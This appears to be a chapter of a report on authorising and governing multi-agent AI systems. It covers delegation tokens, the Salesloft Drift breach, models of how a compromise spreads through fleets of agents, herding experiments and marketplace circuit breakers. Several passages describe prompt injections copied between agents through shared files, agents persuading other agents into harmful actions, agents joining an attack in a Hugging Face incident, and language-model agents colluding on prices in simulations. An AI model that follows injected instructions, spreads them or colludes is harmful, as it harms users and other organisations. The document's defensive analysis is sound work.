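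Short-lived tokens reduce the problem. Maria's grant could last until Friday while its token lasts five minutes, and the server would renew the token only if the grant still stood. Under the intersection rule, a token passed to a sub-agent can't outlive the one above it, so a withdrawal takes effect within five minutes, however long the chain. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials partly for this reason. Five minutes is still a long time for a program that can make hundreds of purchases a minute. South's white paper suggests also limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, though agents with separate copies would need a shared count, just as they need a shared ledger.

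Withdrawing authority doesn't undo what the agents have already done. If they have paid for the flight but not the hotel, Maria still has a plane ticket, and the travel agent may have lost the access it needs to cancel it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the response depend on whether the task is reversible. If Maria has only changed her plans, it would be sensible to immediately withdraw the agent's right to spend but leave its right to cancel. If she suspects that someone has taken over the agent, the system should withdraw all of its authority.

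### How tokens implement the limits

With **OAuth token exchange**, the travel agent sends its token to the authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the booking agent. The server checks its policy and issues a new token with Maria as the subject, the booking agent as the actor and fewer scopes. Revocation is simpler because one server controls the access agents pass on, but every handover requires a call to that server.

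The token can also list earlier actors, such as the travel agent. But under the token exchange standard, that list is for information only, and services are supposed to base their decisions on the current actor and the token's main contents. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It criticizes token exchange for not defining how to keep a verifiable chain over several steps, and proposes a new field for this purpose. Without such a field, the payment service has to trust that the server narrowed the rights correctly each time.

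**Macaroons**, which researchers at Google and their co-authors introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow a token without contacting anyone. Suppose Maria's bank issues one. The bank has a secret key *k* and calculates a signature from the token's identifier:

s<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The travel agent receives the identifier and s<sub>0</sub>. To add the restriction "one flight, up to 320 dollars", it calculates

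s<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>0</sub>, restriction)

and gives the booking agent the identifier, the restriction and s<sub>1</sub>, but not s<sub>0</sub>. The booking agent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove the first, because it would need s<sub>0</sub> and can't work that out from s<sub>1</sub>. When the payment request reaches the bank, the bank starts from *k*, repeats the calculation and checks that the payment meets every restriction. This enforces the intersection rule automatically.

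Only someone with the secret key can check a macaroon. Biscuits, a later type of token, use public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check them. Holders can narrow either type offline, which suits agents at companies that share no server. But the issuer may not know how many narrower tokens exist or who has them, which makes revocation harder than with token exchange. Neither type solves the double-spending problem, because a limit of "up to 320 dollars" applies separately to each copy unless the bank keeps a ledger.

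### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 showed how much can depend on one company's stored tokens. Drift is a chat agent for company websites, owned by the software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce databases, which hold sales contacts and support requests, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

Salesloft later said that an attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and obtained the tokens there. Google's threat analysts reported that between 8 and 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched the data for passwords and access keys. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Google later found that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read e-mail in a small number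 of Google Workspace accounts.

Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, the best public figure for the breach's reach, though the attacker may not have stolen data from all of them. The security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks were among those that confirmed they were affected. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data, so one set of stolen credentials could have led to others.

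The attacker had genuine tokens that Salesforce accepted, and so didn't need to manipulate a language model. The same breach could have happened to an integration with no AI in it, so it is evidence about how companies store and limit delegated authority. Narrower rights would probably have helped most. A chat agent has to look up customers and record enquiries, but it rarely needs to export years of support requests. Binding each token to a key held by the legitimate user would also have helped, unless the attacker could have taken the keys from the same systems. Central revocation worked, but it came 12 days after the attacker first used the stolen tokens.

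### Goals that scopes can't express

OAuth scopes suit requests that a developer can list in advance, such as reading a calendar. Maria wants to arrive at the conference rested, pay a fair price and not miss her daughter's concert. An OAuth server can limit the price, but it has no scope for "rested". If the server allows only approved airlines and times, the agent may be unable to book a better flight that nobody anticipated.

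South and colleagues separate limits on resources from limits on tasks. Resource limits are easier to enforce because a system can list the resources and control access to them without a language model. They propose that users write their limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into formal rules, and then check those rules. For example, Maria might write "Use my calendar, but don't look at anything private." The model could exclude entries marked private, but the agent could then still see a doctor's appointment she had never marked. She might not notice the gap in a long list of rules. An attacker could also try to manipulate the translating model. South and colleagues therefore make resource limits the main protection and treat task limits as guidance. They leave testing the accuracy of the translation to future work.

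Their method also works between agents. The travel agent could send its limits to the booking agent in plain language, and the booking agent would reply with its formal interpretation, such as "one flight, at most 320 dollars, no calendar access". The travel agent or Maria could correct any misunderstanding before the booking agent starts.

When an agent needs more authority partway through a task, the server can send Maria a request on her phone and let the agent continue with other work. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what she wanted. She first signs an instruction, such as to buy a flight to Lisbon for under 320 dollars. She then either signs the particular purchase or lets the agent complete it if it meets her conditions exactly. The record would make disputes easier to settle, but it can't show whether the agent chose well, for example if it bought a cheap flight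 with a nine-hour stopover.

### Responsibility along the chain

South and colleagues' framework uses three tokens. Maria logs in through an OpenID provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites, and gets an ordinary ID token. She registers her travel agent with the provider, which gives the agent its own ID token. She then signs a delegation token that refers to both and contains the agent's limits and an expiry time. A service that trusts the provider can check all three before it accepts a request. The design builds on software that many companies already run, though Maria may have to log in separately for each service.

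South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation is more cautious about existing standards. It finds that they work well when one company controls both the agent and its tools and the user is present, but that they may fall short when agents work alone or cross company boundaries. It also raises a case that Maria's chain leaves out, in which an agent in a shared chat channel serves ten people with different permissions. No popular protocol supports this. If the agent uses the widest permissions in the group, it could reveal a salary file to people who are not allowed to open it.

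Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, are more concerned with responsibility. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may carry out a slightly wrong request because it breaks no rule, and pass the error to the next agent. They want agents to question such requests or refer them to a person. They also want agents to delegate only work whose result someone can check, and to split up anything too vague to verify.

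The travel agent may have no contract with the payment service and no way to observe its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the booking agent monitor the payment service and send the travel agent a signed report. The travel agent then has to judge only how well the booking agent monitors others. This is practical, but the booking agent would be reporting on a supplier it had chosen. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify the monitoring. A receipt directly from the airline would give Maria better evidence that the ticket exists.

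Their paper presents a framework but no tested system. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment protocol for agents, describes the framework as conceptual and offers its own mechanisms to meet the framework's requirements.

### The state of the standards

Many of the current proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents for the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A draft gains some standing when an IETF working group adopts it, but it still isn't a standard.

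By 9 September 2026, a working group on the identity of running software had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a new document under the group's own name. Kasselman and colleagues work at companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the login company Okta. Their draft combines existing standards rather than inventing a new protocol. One rule addresses prompt injection by barring the language model from ever having access to the agent's credentials. The runtime adds the credentials to a request after the model has produced it, so a manipulated model cannot reveal them. The model could still request a harmful action that the credentials allow.

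*Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), by Carleton of Anthropic, adapts this approach to platforms that run many agents for each customer. A service would establish trust in the platform once instead of registering every agent. The expired *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* covered task context, limits and delegation chains.

| Draft | Contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Best practice for agent identity and access | Adopted by a working group and replaced by its own draft |
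| *OAuth Chain Delegation* | A verifiable record of each handover | Dated March 2026, with expiry set for 18 September 2026 |
| Sweeney | Cascading revocation, and tokens hidden from agents | Dated July 2026, expires 29 January 2027 |
| Carleton | Access for platforms with many agents | Dated August 2026, expires 4 February 2027 |
| Kumar | Narrower tokens through token exchange | Dated August 2026, expires 3 March 2027 |
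| *Agent Authorization Profile* | Structured limits and delegation chains | Expired |

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents and invited comments. The paper describes a possible project and sets no requirements. Companies have mature standards for parts of the problem, such as login and token exchange, but no agreed standard for a whole chain like Maria's. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

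### Surveillance and lock-in

The records that make agents accountable could also be used to track people. If Maria's travel, health and banking agents all log in through one OpenID provider, that provider can connect her activities even if each website has a record of only a few of them. South and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own design. The risk may be greater with agents than with ordinary logins, because agents could use many more services on her behalf than she would visit herself.

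Giving each website a different pseudonym for Maria stops the websites from matching their records, but the provider can still match them. Verifiable credentials offer stronger protection. They are signed statements that an agent can present without involving the provider each time. With a suitable credential, the booking agent could prove that it may spend 320 dollars without revealing Maria's name or her other permissions.

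Such credentials make abuse harder to trace. If nobody can link an agent's credential to a person, that person is protected from tracking but also can't be held accountable if the agent commits fraud. A court or other trusted party could have the power to reveal the link, but it might misuse that power. The requirements should probably depend on the action. An agent that looks up a timetable doesn't need a verified owner. For a payment, Maria's bank already knows who she is, and the airline needs the passenger's name but otherwise mostly needs assurance that the bank will pay.

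Lock-in is partly a commercial problem, because a company that registers all its agents with one vendor may find it expensive to leave. Microsoft, Okta and others sell identity systems for agents, and South's white paper warns that these work together only to a limited extent. Open standards are the usual answer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* goes further with decentralised identifiers, which let a person issue and revoke an agent's authority under an identity that no single provider controls. But open formats don't oblige anyone to accept every agent. If large websites admitted only agents from a few known platforms, Maria's agent might be unable to book her a flight even though she owned its identity.

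## Spread and feedback across connected agents

When many agents fail at about the same time, either something they all depend on has failed or one agent's failure has led to the others. A bad model update that reaches 300 agents at once is a common shock. Failure can also spread if an agent follows an instruction in a malicious email and copies it into a shared file, where the next agent might read it, follow it and copy it too. Cutting the links between agents can stop spread but won't fix a faulty update, which the operator has to withdraw.

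An investigator can't tell from the number of failures whether a failure spread between agents or the agents failed separately from a shared cause. Timing can also mislead, because agents may install the same faulty update hours apart and fail one after another, as if the failure had spread. To establish that a failure spread, the investigator needs records of what each agent received and from whom.

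### The threshold for a large outbreak

How far a compromise spreads depends mainly on the branching ratio, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply a standard result about random networks to fleets of AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and the views in it are their own.

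Their Theorem 2.7 rests on four assumptions. The compromise starts at one agent chosen at random. Any two agents are equally likely to share a link. The compromise crosses each link with the same probability, whatever happens on the other links. Finally, the fleet is very large, because the theorem describes what happens as its size grows without limit.

If each agent has *c* links on average and the compromise crosses each with probability *q*, the branching ratio is β = *cq*. Below 1, an outbreak ends after a few agents, however large the fleet. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the whole fleet, where

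S = 1 − e<sup>−βS</sup>

An agent stays uncompromised only if the compromise crosses none of its links to compromised agents. When a share *S* of the fleet is compromised, the compromise would cross βS of an agent's links on average, and the probability that it crosses none is e<sup>−βS</sup>.

Suppose each agent in a fleet of 10,000 can reach 8 others through shared credentials and tools, and passes on a compromise to each with probability 0.1. These figures are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee don't estimate theirs from data either. The ratio is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, those compromise 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

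If the agents can also message each other, a compromised agent may persuade another to take the harmful action without exploiting any flaw in the other agent's software. If it can message 4 further agents and each complies with probability 0.1, this adds 0.4 to the ratio, which becomes 1.2. The equation then gives S ≈ 0.31, so a large outbreak reaches about 3,100 agents. In this model, the probability that a compromise becomes a large outbreak is also about 31 percent, and the other outbreaks end after about six agents on average.

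A common shock can start many outbreaks at once. If a poisoned package compromises a share *g* of the fleet directly, the equation becomes S = 1 − (1 − g)e<sup>−βS</sup>. With 100 agents compromised at the start, a ratio of 0.8 leads to about 450 compromised agents in total, and a ratio of 1.2 leads to about 3,500. At the higher ratio, a large outbreak is now almost certain because only one of the 100 has to start it.

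Nagaraj and Lee checked Theorem 2.7 on simulated networks of 4,000 agents. Above the threshold, the share of agents reached differed from the formula's prediction by 0.005 on average. This confirms the algebra, but the simulations used the theorem's assumptions, so the close match is not evidence about real fleets of agents.

### Dividing the fleet

If an operator divides the fleet into *m* isolated segments of equal size, an outbreak that starts in one segment can't leave it. By the theorem, the outbreak then reaches at most S/m of the fleet. With four segments and a ratio of 1.2, the limit is about 8 percent, or 780 agents.

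This formula assumes that agents have as many links as before, all inside their own segment. If the operator removed every link between segments without replacing any, agents in a random network would lose about three quarters of their links, and the ratio would fall to 0.3. The table compares the possibilities for the same fleet.

| Arrangement | Branching ratio | Agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
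| Technical links only | 0.8 | 5 on average |
| Technical and message links | 1.2 | About 3,100 in a large outbreak |
| Four segments, 12 links per agent, none between segments | 1.2 | About 780 in a large outbreak |
| The same, but messages still cross between segments | 1.2 | About 3,100 in a large outbreak |
| Four segments, all links between them removed and not replaced | 0.3 | 1.4 on average |

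Segments that block technical links but not messages may therefore achieve nothing. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if persuasion alone has a ratio above 1 in a fleet, a large outbreak reaches at least the share that persuasion would reach by itself, however many technical segments the operator creates. They add that nobody currently restricts who may message whom in this way. Removing links reduces the risk much more than rearranging them, but the agents may need the removed links for their work.

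The limit of S/m also applies only to an outbreak that starts at a single point. An attacker who compromises an agent in every segment can bring back the full 3,100. This is easy if sending the same malicious e-mail to four departments is enough, so segments protect better against accidents than against a determined attacker.

### When the two kinds of spread add up

Adding 0.8 and 0.4 is correct only under the assumptions of Theorem 2.21. The most important assumption is that an agent compromised by persuasion becomes as infectious as one compromised by an exploit, and can spread the compromise through technical links as well as messages.

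If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, a large outbreak requires one of the two ratios to exceed 1 by itself, and neither does in the example. Each persuaded agent accounts for 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 compromises on average, including its own, and an outbreak that begins with a technical exploit reaches an average of (1 + 0.4 × 1.7)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 8 agents. The same measured probabilities could therefore lead to eight compromised agents or thousands, depending on what persuaded agents do next.

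Nagaraj and Lee think their condition usually holds in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. The condition is less plausible for an agent persuaded to make a payment, because the payment contains nothing that could compromise the next agent. They still recommend that supervisors use the sum as a cautious upper bound.

The theorem also assumes that message links are independent of technical links. In practice, agents that share tools are often the ones that message each other. Overlapping links reach fewer different agents, which lowers the ratio, but both kinds of link may also concentrate on a few well-connected agents, which raises it. Nagaraj and Lee do not settle which effect is stronger.

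Running different models in one fleet should reduce the spread of technical exploits, since an exploit written for one program often fails on another. Nagaraj and Lee suspect that persuasion transfers between models more easily, because a false pretext is written for a task rather than a particular model. Pirch and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw suggest that it transfers only partly, since many of them failed when the model changed, but none of those attacks came from another agent.

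### How real networks differ

Real networks have hubs, such as an agent that hands out work to all the others. Suppose 90 percent of agents have 4 links and 10 percent have 44, so that the average is still 8. Hubs then hold 55 percent of all link ends, so a compromise that crosses a link reaches a hub 55 percent of the time. A hub can pass it on through 43 other links, and an ordinary agent through 3. The average is 0.55 × 43 + 0.45 × 3 = 25 onward links. With a probability of 0.1 per link, the branching ratio is 2.5, compared with 0.8 when calculated from the average of 8 links.

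Clustering usually limits the spread of an attack, because when the agents in a team are linked mostly to each other, many attempts to spread reach agents that are already compromised.

The assumption that each link transmits independently is also doubtful when agents run the same model, because the same text tends to work on all of them. If one malicious text in ten works on every agent and the rest work on none, the average probability per link is still 0.1 and the average ratio is still 0.8. But nine of the ten texts don't spread at all, while the tenth has a ratio of 8 and compromises nearly the whole fleet. Averaging over many attacks could make such a fleet look safe.

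The theorem also leaves out time and the reactions of defenders. If an operator isolates each compromised agent after it has made half of its attempts to spread, the ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and an outbreak averages 2.5 agents. This benefit depends heavily on how quickly the operator acts. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents on the message board joined the attack within hours, long before OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach. The board was also an extreme hub, since one post could reach every agent that read it.

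Nagaraj and Lee say that a threshold still exists when the network's shape changes, but its exact position shifts. This seems a fair reading of the theorem. The theorem gives a good reason to limit which agents can reach which others, but a calculated ratio of 0.8 doesn't prove that a fleet is safe.

### Feedback without a compromise

Agents can also amplify each other's mistakes when no attacker is involved. A trading agent may sell because other agents are selling, and a coding agent may approve a change because three others have approved it.

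Nagaraj and Lee model feedback between agents by letting each agent's harm depend partly on the average harm done by the others. The weight on that average, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much agents defer to each other. Their Theorem 2.16 shows that average harm across the fleet is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without deference, so it is twice as high at λ = 0.5 and ten times as high at λ = 0.9.

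A constant level of deference between agents doesn't make a large fleet's total harm less predictable. If the agents' own errors are independent, they average out before deference multiplies them, so the operator faces higher but steady harm. Deference also multiplies the effect of any common shock. A systemic risk is the risk that a failure impairs a whole system or a large part of it, beyond the component where it began. Nagaraj and Lee reject the idea that communication between agents is a systemic risk in itself. Anyone who claims it is should be able to say what the communication amplifies.

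Their Theorem 2.18 covers deference that rises under stress. In their example, agents' own errors cause an average harm of 0.15, in arbitrary units. Normally λ is 0.1, which raises average harm to 0.15/(1 − 0.1) = 0.167. In the 3 percent of periods when conditions are bad, λ rises to 0.6 and average harm to 0.15/(1 − 0.6) = 0.375. The long-run mean is 0.173, but the average over the worst 5 percent of periods is 0.292.

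Adding more agents doesn't reduce this figure, because their deference rises at the same time. Using different models doesn't help either, since the theorem already assumes that the agents share no model, prompt or tool. Nagaraj and Lee overstate this when they write that the agents hold nothing in common, because the agents share the stressful event that makes all of them more deferential. The result is still important for anyone who relies on variety among models for protection, because it shows that a shared environment can create common risk even without a shared model.

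One remedy is to divide the agents into groups that respond only to their own members. In the example, the gap between the worst periods and the mean falls from about 0.12 with one group to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. But this works only if the groups come under stress independently, and a market panic would affect them all.

### Do AI agents herd?

Hansen and Lee (2025), whose results Nagaraj and Lee summarise, tested language models in an experiment previously run with financial professionals. Each participant receives a private signal about whether an asset is worth buying, and can follow it or go along with the other traders. An information cascade occurs when traders ignore their own signals and follow the crowd.

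The models herded less than people. They followed their own signal 61 to 97 percent of the time, while the professionals did so 46 to 51 percent of the time. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20 percent for people.

When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, the models began to join profitable cascades, although they passed up most of them. They also joined more cascades that lost money than they had without the guidance. A company that tunes its agents for profit could therefore unintentionally make them more deferential, and a test of the untuned model wouldn't reveal the change.

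In another version, the researchers reversed the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Although they restated the probabilities in full, about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors, and cascade trading increased. This looks more like evidence of a common shock, in which one misleading format causes many agents to make the same mistake, than of persuasion between agents. Nagaraj and Lee take it as a sign that such persuasion has a real chance of working, but the link is weak because a confusing label isn't a request from another agent.

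The experiment did not test whether deference rises under stress. Theorem 2.18 assumes that it does, and Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption a conjecture. The low rates of herding are reassuring about trading under ordinary conditions, but a trading game provides little evidence about whether coding or purchasing agents defer to each other.

### Small changes and unstable reactions

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats spread and feedback as part of a wider group of problems, and notes that most work on AI safety has studied single systems. Under "network effects", it warns that minor changes in agents or their connections can dramatically change how the whole group behaves. If the probability of spread is 0.1 per link, for example, raising the average number of links from 9 to 11 raises the branching ratio from 0.9 to 1.1. The expected outbreak is 10 agents before the change,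 and afterwards a large outbreak can reach 18 percent of the fleet. No single agent has changed much, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

The same work uses the term "destabilising dynamics" for the feedback loops that can arise when systems adapt to one another. For example, two shops might use pricing agents that react to each other. One always charges 30 percent more than its rival, perhaps because it buys the item from the rival only after a customer orders. The other always charges 1 percent less than the first. Either rule would be reasonable if the other shop's price were fixed, but together they multiply the price by 1.30 × 0.99 = 1.287 in every round, so it rises more than twelvefold in ten rounds.

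Nagaraj and Lee's formula for deference does not cover such runaway cases, because it applies only when λ is below 1 and gives only the level at which the agents settle. A price cap or a limit on how often the agents may change prices would stop this loop. The operator of one shop could impose either measure without the other shop's cooperation, which makes the problem easier to fix than an outbreak that spreads between companies.

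### How experts rank multi-agent risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and may then revise their answers. This one had three rounds, from September to November 2025. One kind of risk assessed was multi-agent risks, which included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities.

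The experts put the probability of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks by 2030 at between 5 and 10 percent, assuming that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts still rated five other risks as more severe: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among the five they most often chose as a top concern, either.

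That probability calls for caution because, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more likely to take part. Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

The ranking is also a weak guide to priorities. On a scale from 1 to 5, the top five risks had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49, so small differences in wording could have changed their order. The categories overlap. If a prompt injection spread through a bank's agents and a criminal used it to steal money, the harm could count as a multi-agent risk, a security vulnerability or a cyberattack. The survey also predates the Hugging Face incident, which might have changed some answers.

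In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, one expert asked who could audit agents linked across several continents, and predicted that with 100 or 200 of them nobody would know what was going on. The Hugging Face incident showed that this can happen even inside a single company.

### What would calibrate the model

The danger of an outbreak today depends on how many agents can reach each other. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues wrote that agents were beginning to interact across business units and organisations, and that some were meeting unknown parties on the open internet. If such connections are still few, an outbreak across many companies is less likely than one among a single company's agents.

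An operator could start by recording which other agents can receive text or files from each agent, including through shared memory and unintended channels such as OpenAI's package store. The full list is more useful than the average number of recipients, because a few highly connected agents can greatly raise the ratio.

The next step would be to measure transmission directly in an isolated copy of the fleet. A tester could give one agent a harmless instruction to leave a mark and pass the instruction on, then count how many other agents receive it directly from that agent. If 100 trials gave an average of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.0, which is narrow enough to tell 0.8 from 1.2. Showing that a ratio of 0.95 was below 1 would take about 1,500 trials. Each trial should use a different text, since repeating one text 100 times would only show how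 well that text works.

Researchers could use the same trials to track what persuaded agents pass on, which could settle whether technical and persuasive spread add to each other. They could also record how quickly the instruction spreads and how long the operator takes to notice it. The results would still apply only to the attacks tested, and a real attacker would look for a more effective one.

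To test deference, Nagaraj and Lee propose repeating the herding experiment while giving the models less time, conflicting signals or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. If the models defer no more under those conditions than under normal ones, Theorem 2.18 has no practical importance and only the simpler multiplier still applies.

A surge in failures can occur because failures spread between agents, a shock hits many agents at once, or agents defer to one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that failure totals alone can't distinguish these causes, so records of past failures are a poor substitute for experiments. An operator could randomly vary which agents may contact each other and compare how often the groups fail. If agents with fewer contacts failed just as often, the cause would probably be something the agents shared.

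## Who can govern a shared agent platform

An operator can run such experiments only on agents it has authority over. Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework, written at the Gradient Institute for an Australian government department, sorts deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds every agent in an interaction. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations share rules that they negotiate themselves or accept from a platform. In open environments, agents meet with no central authority, and any common rules are voluntary.

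### One purchase under three kinds of governance

Reid and colleagues describe a company whose agent buys server hardware. The company mistakenly lets it spend up to $20,000, then notices during the several days of negotiation and lowers the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The original example is set in an online marketplace, but the same mistake would have different consequences under each kind of governance.

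Suppose first that the agent orders from the company's own hardware store, which is run by another of the company's agents. The company can identify both agents, change their limits and stop them. An investigator may have to piece the events together from both agents' records, but the company owns those records. Nobody outside the company has lost anything, so it can settle the matter in its internal accounts.

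In the marketplace, the seller's agent belongs to another firm. The buyer can stop its own agent but can't stop the seller from shipping the servers. The marketplace can suspend either agent. To find out what went wrong, someone has to combine records from all three. In practice, the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would let the buyer cancel in time, but the seller may already have turned away another customer, so the rules also have to settle who bears that loss.

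On the open internet, the buyer may not know which company is behind the seller's agent, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. The buyer can restrict its own agent and refuse to deal with strangers. If the servers never arrive, it has only its own records to use in an investigation, and it has to find the seller before it can sue.

| Task | One organisation | Shared rules | No central authority |
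|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an agent | The organisation | The marketplace, through its registry | Anyone, if the agent uses a voluntary identity scheme |
| Limit it | The organisation | Its owner, and the marketplace for conduct there | Its owner |
| Stop it | The organisation | Its owner, or the marketplace by suspending it | Its owner, though others can refuse to deal with it |
| Investigate it | The organisation | The members together, if their logs can be joined | Each party, from its own records |
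| Compensate a victim | The organisation | Whoever the agreement makes responsible | The owner, if the victim can find it and win in court |

A company can leave the first category without noticing. If it builds a service for human customers and one of them connects an agent, the company no longer governs every agent involved. A deployment can also move the other way, toward shared rules. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase. Two strangers' agents could then share rules for payment but have none for delivery. The three categories therefore seem more useful when applied to each task than to a whole deployment.

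### Controls that need a platform or a group

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as systems outside the agents that attribute actions, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm. It compares this infrastructure to traffic lights, which govern how drivers interact, whereas training improves individual drivers. A company can use some of this infrastructure alone, such as a way to undo its own agent's mistakes, but an agent's identifier is of little use until other companies recognise it.

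A shared identity registry links each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for purposes such as legal action. An identifier could also tie sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking parts wouldn't hide who started it. But if the registry's records leaked, attackers could learn which agents are valuable and which websites they visit.

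No widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which solved a similar problem for website encryption by issuing certificates free and automatically. They see no equivalent for agents, and a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control.

Joining logs across companies requires common identifiers and protection against later changes. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the company to its account, even if the account is false. In the server purchase, investigators could use joined logs to see that the limit changed before the agent accepted the price. The logs would help less if ten agents had each acted reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions, because no single step would have been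 decisive.

Admission rules let a marketplace refuse agents that have no accountable owner. Without such rules, one person could register 50 agents and have them recommend each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. A marketplace could also require members to test their agents together before trading, since no member acting alone can test another's agents.

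A marketplace might accept only certified agents, but the certifier may be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and often didn't check them. In 2009 Edelman found that the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, because certification had attracted the sites that most needed to look respectable.

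Some harm shows up only in data from many companies. Pricing agents can settle on high prices by observing each other, without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found German petrol stations' margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but agents built on language models have also colluded in simulations. A marketplace could detect sellers' prices rising together, but if it takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when prices are high and has less reason to look for this.

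Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Public databases mostly record harm that is already known, while companies keep near misses private to protect their reputations. A marketplace could require members to report both harm and near misses. This would help most with failures that spread between companies, because the first company to notice a problem may not be the one where it began.

### How a circuit breaker would work

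A circuit breaker slows or stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them when prices fall too fast. Suppose one hardware seller cuts its price slightly and thousands of buying agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price as demand rises, the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats.

The marketplace could use the share of buyers that change seller within ten minutes as its trigger. If the threshold is too low, the marketplace would stop an ordinary sale, and if it is too high, the marketplace would respond only after most of the damage. Reid and colleagues favour graduated responses, starting with a limit on the rate of orders and ending with a general stop. They would keep the trigger conditions secret for breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But secrecy makes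 it hard for members to plan for a stop or to show that the operator applied the rule unfairly. An outside auditor with access to the thresholds could check whether the operator applied the rule fairly.

The members' agreement must specify who may halt the platform. An automatic trigger is fastest, but the operator's staff also need the power to halt it for problems the trigger doesn't measure. If every member had that power, a seller could halt trading whenever a rival was winning. In open environments, no single operator can halt a failure that crosses several platforms. Reid and colleagues also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have against claims over the halt itself.

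What happens to **unfinished transactions** depends on how far they have got. If the agents are still negotiating over the servers, the marketplace can cancel the transaction. If they have agreed but the cooling-off period is still running, the marketplace should pause that period too, or the buyer could lose its right to cancel while the system is down. If the buyer has paid and the seller hasn't shipped, the marketplace should hold the money until both sides can complete the exchange. Once the servers have shipped, the breaker can't help, and the buyer needs a return or a dispute process.

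**False alarms** can make a breaker do more harm than good. Suppose a one-hour stop costs members $50,000 in lost business, and a stop during a real incident prevents $2 million in losses. Stopping is worthwhile if more than 2.5 percent of alarms are real (50,000/2,000,000). If there are two real incidents a year and the monitor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of all other hours, it will produce about 88 false alarms. Even if it catches both incidents, only 2 of 90 alarms, or 2.2 percent, are real, and the marketplace would do better to ignore them. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about 19 percent.

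A cheaper response can be worthwhile even when a problem is less likely. If slowing orders cost $5,000 and prevented half the losses, it would be worthwhile at only a 0.5 percent probability of a problem. The marketplace could slow trading at the first alarm and stop it only if a person confirmed the problem.

Chan and colleagues propose another way to limit the damage, a separate channel for agents' traffic. During an incident, a marketplace could close this channel and leave its website open to people, so a hospital employee could still order urgent equipment. This wouldn't stop agents that use the ordinary website, and tests can't reliably tell them from people. Chan and colleagues would encourage agents to use the separate channel by making it faster and allowing more requests.

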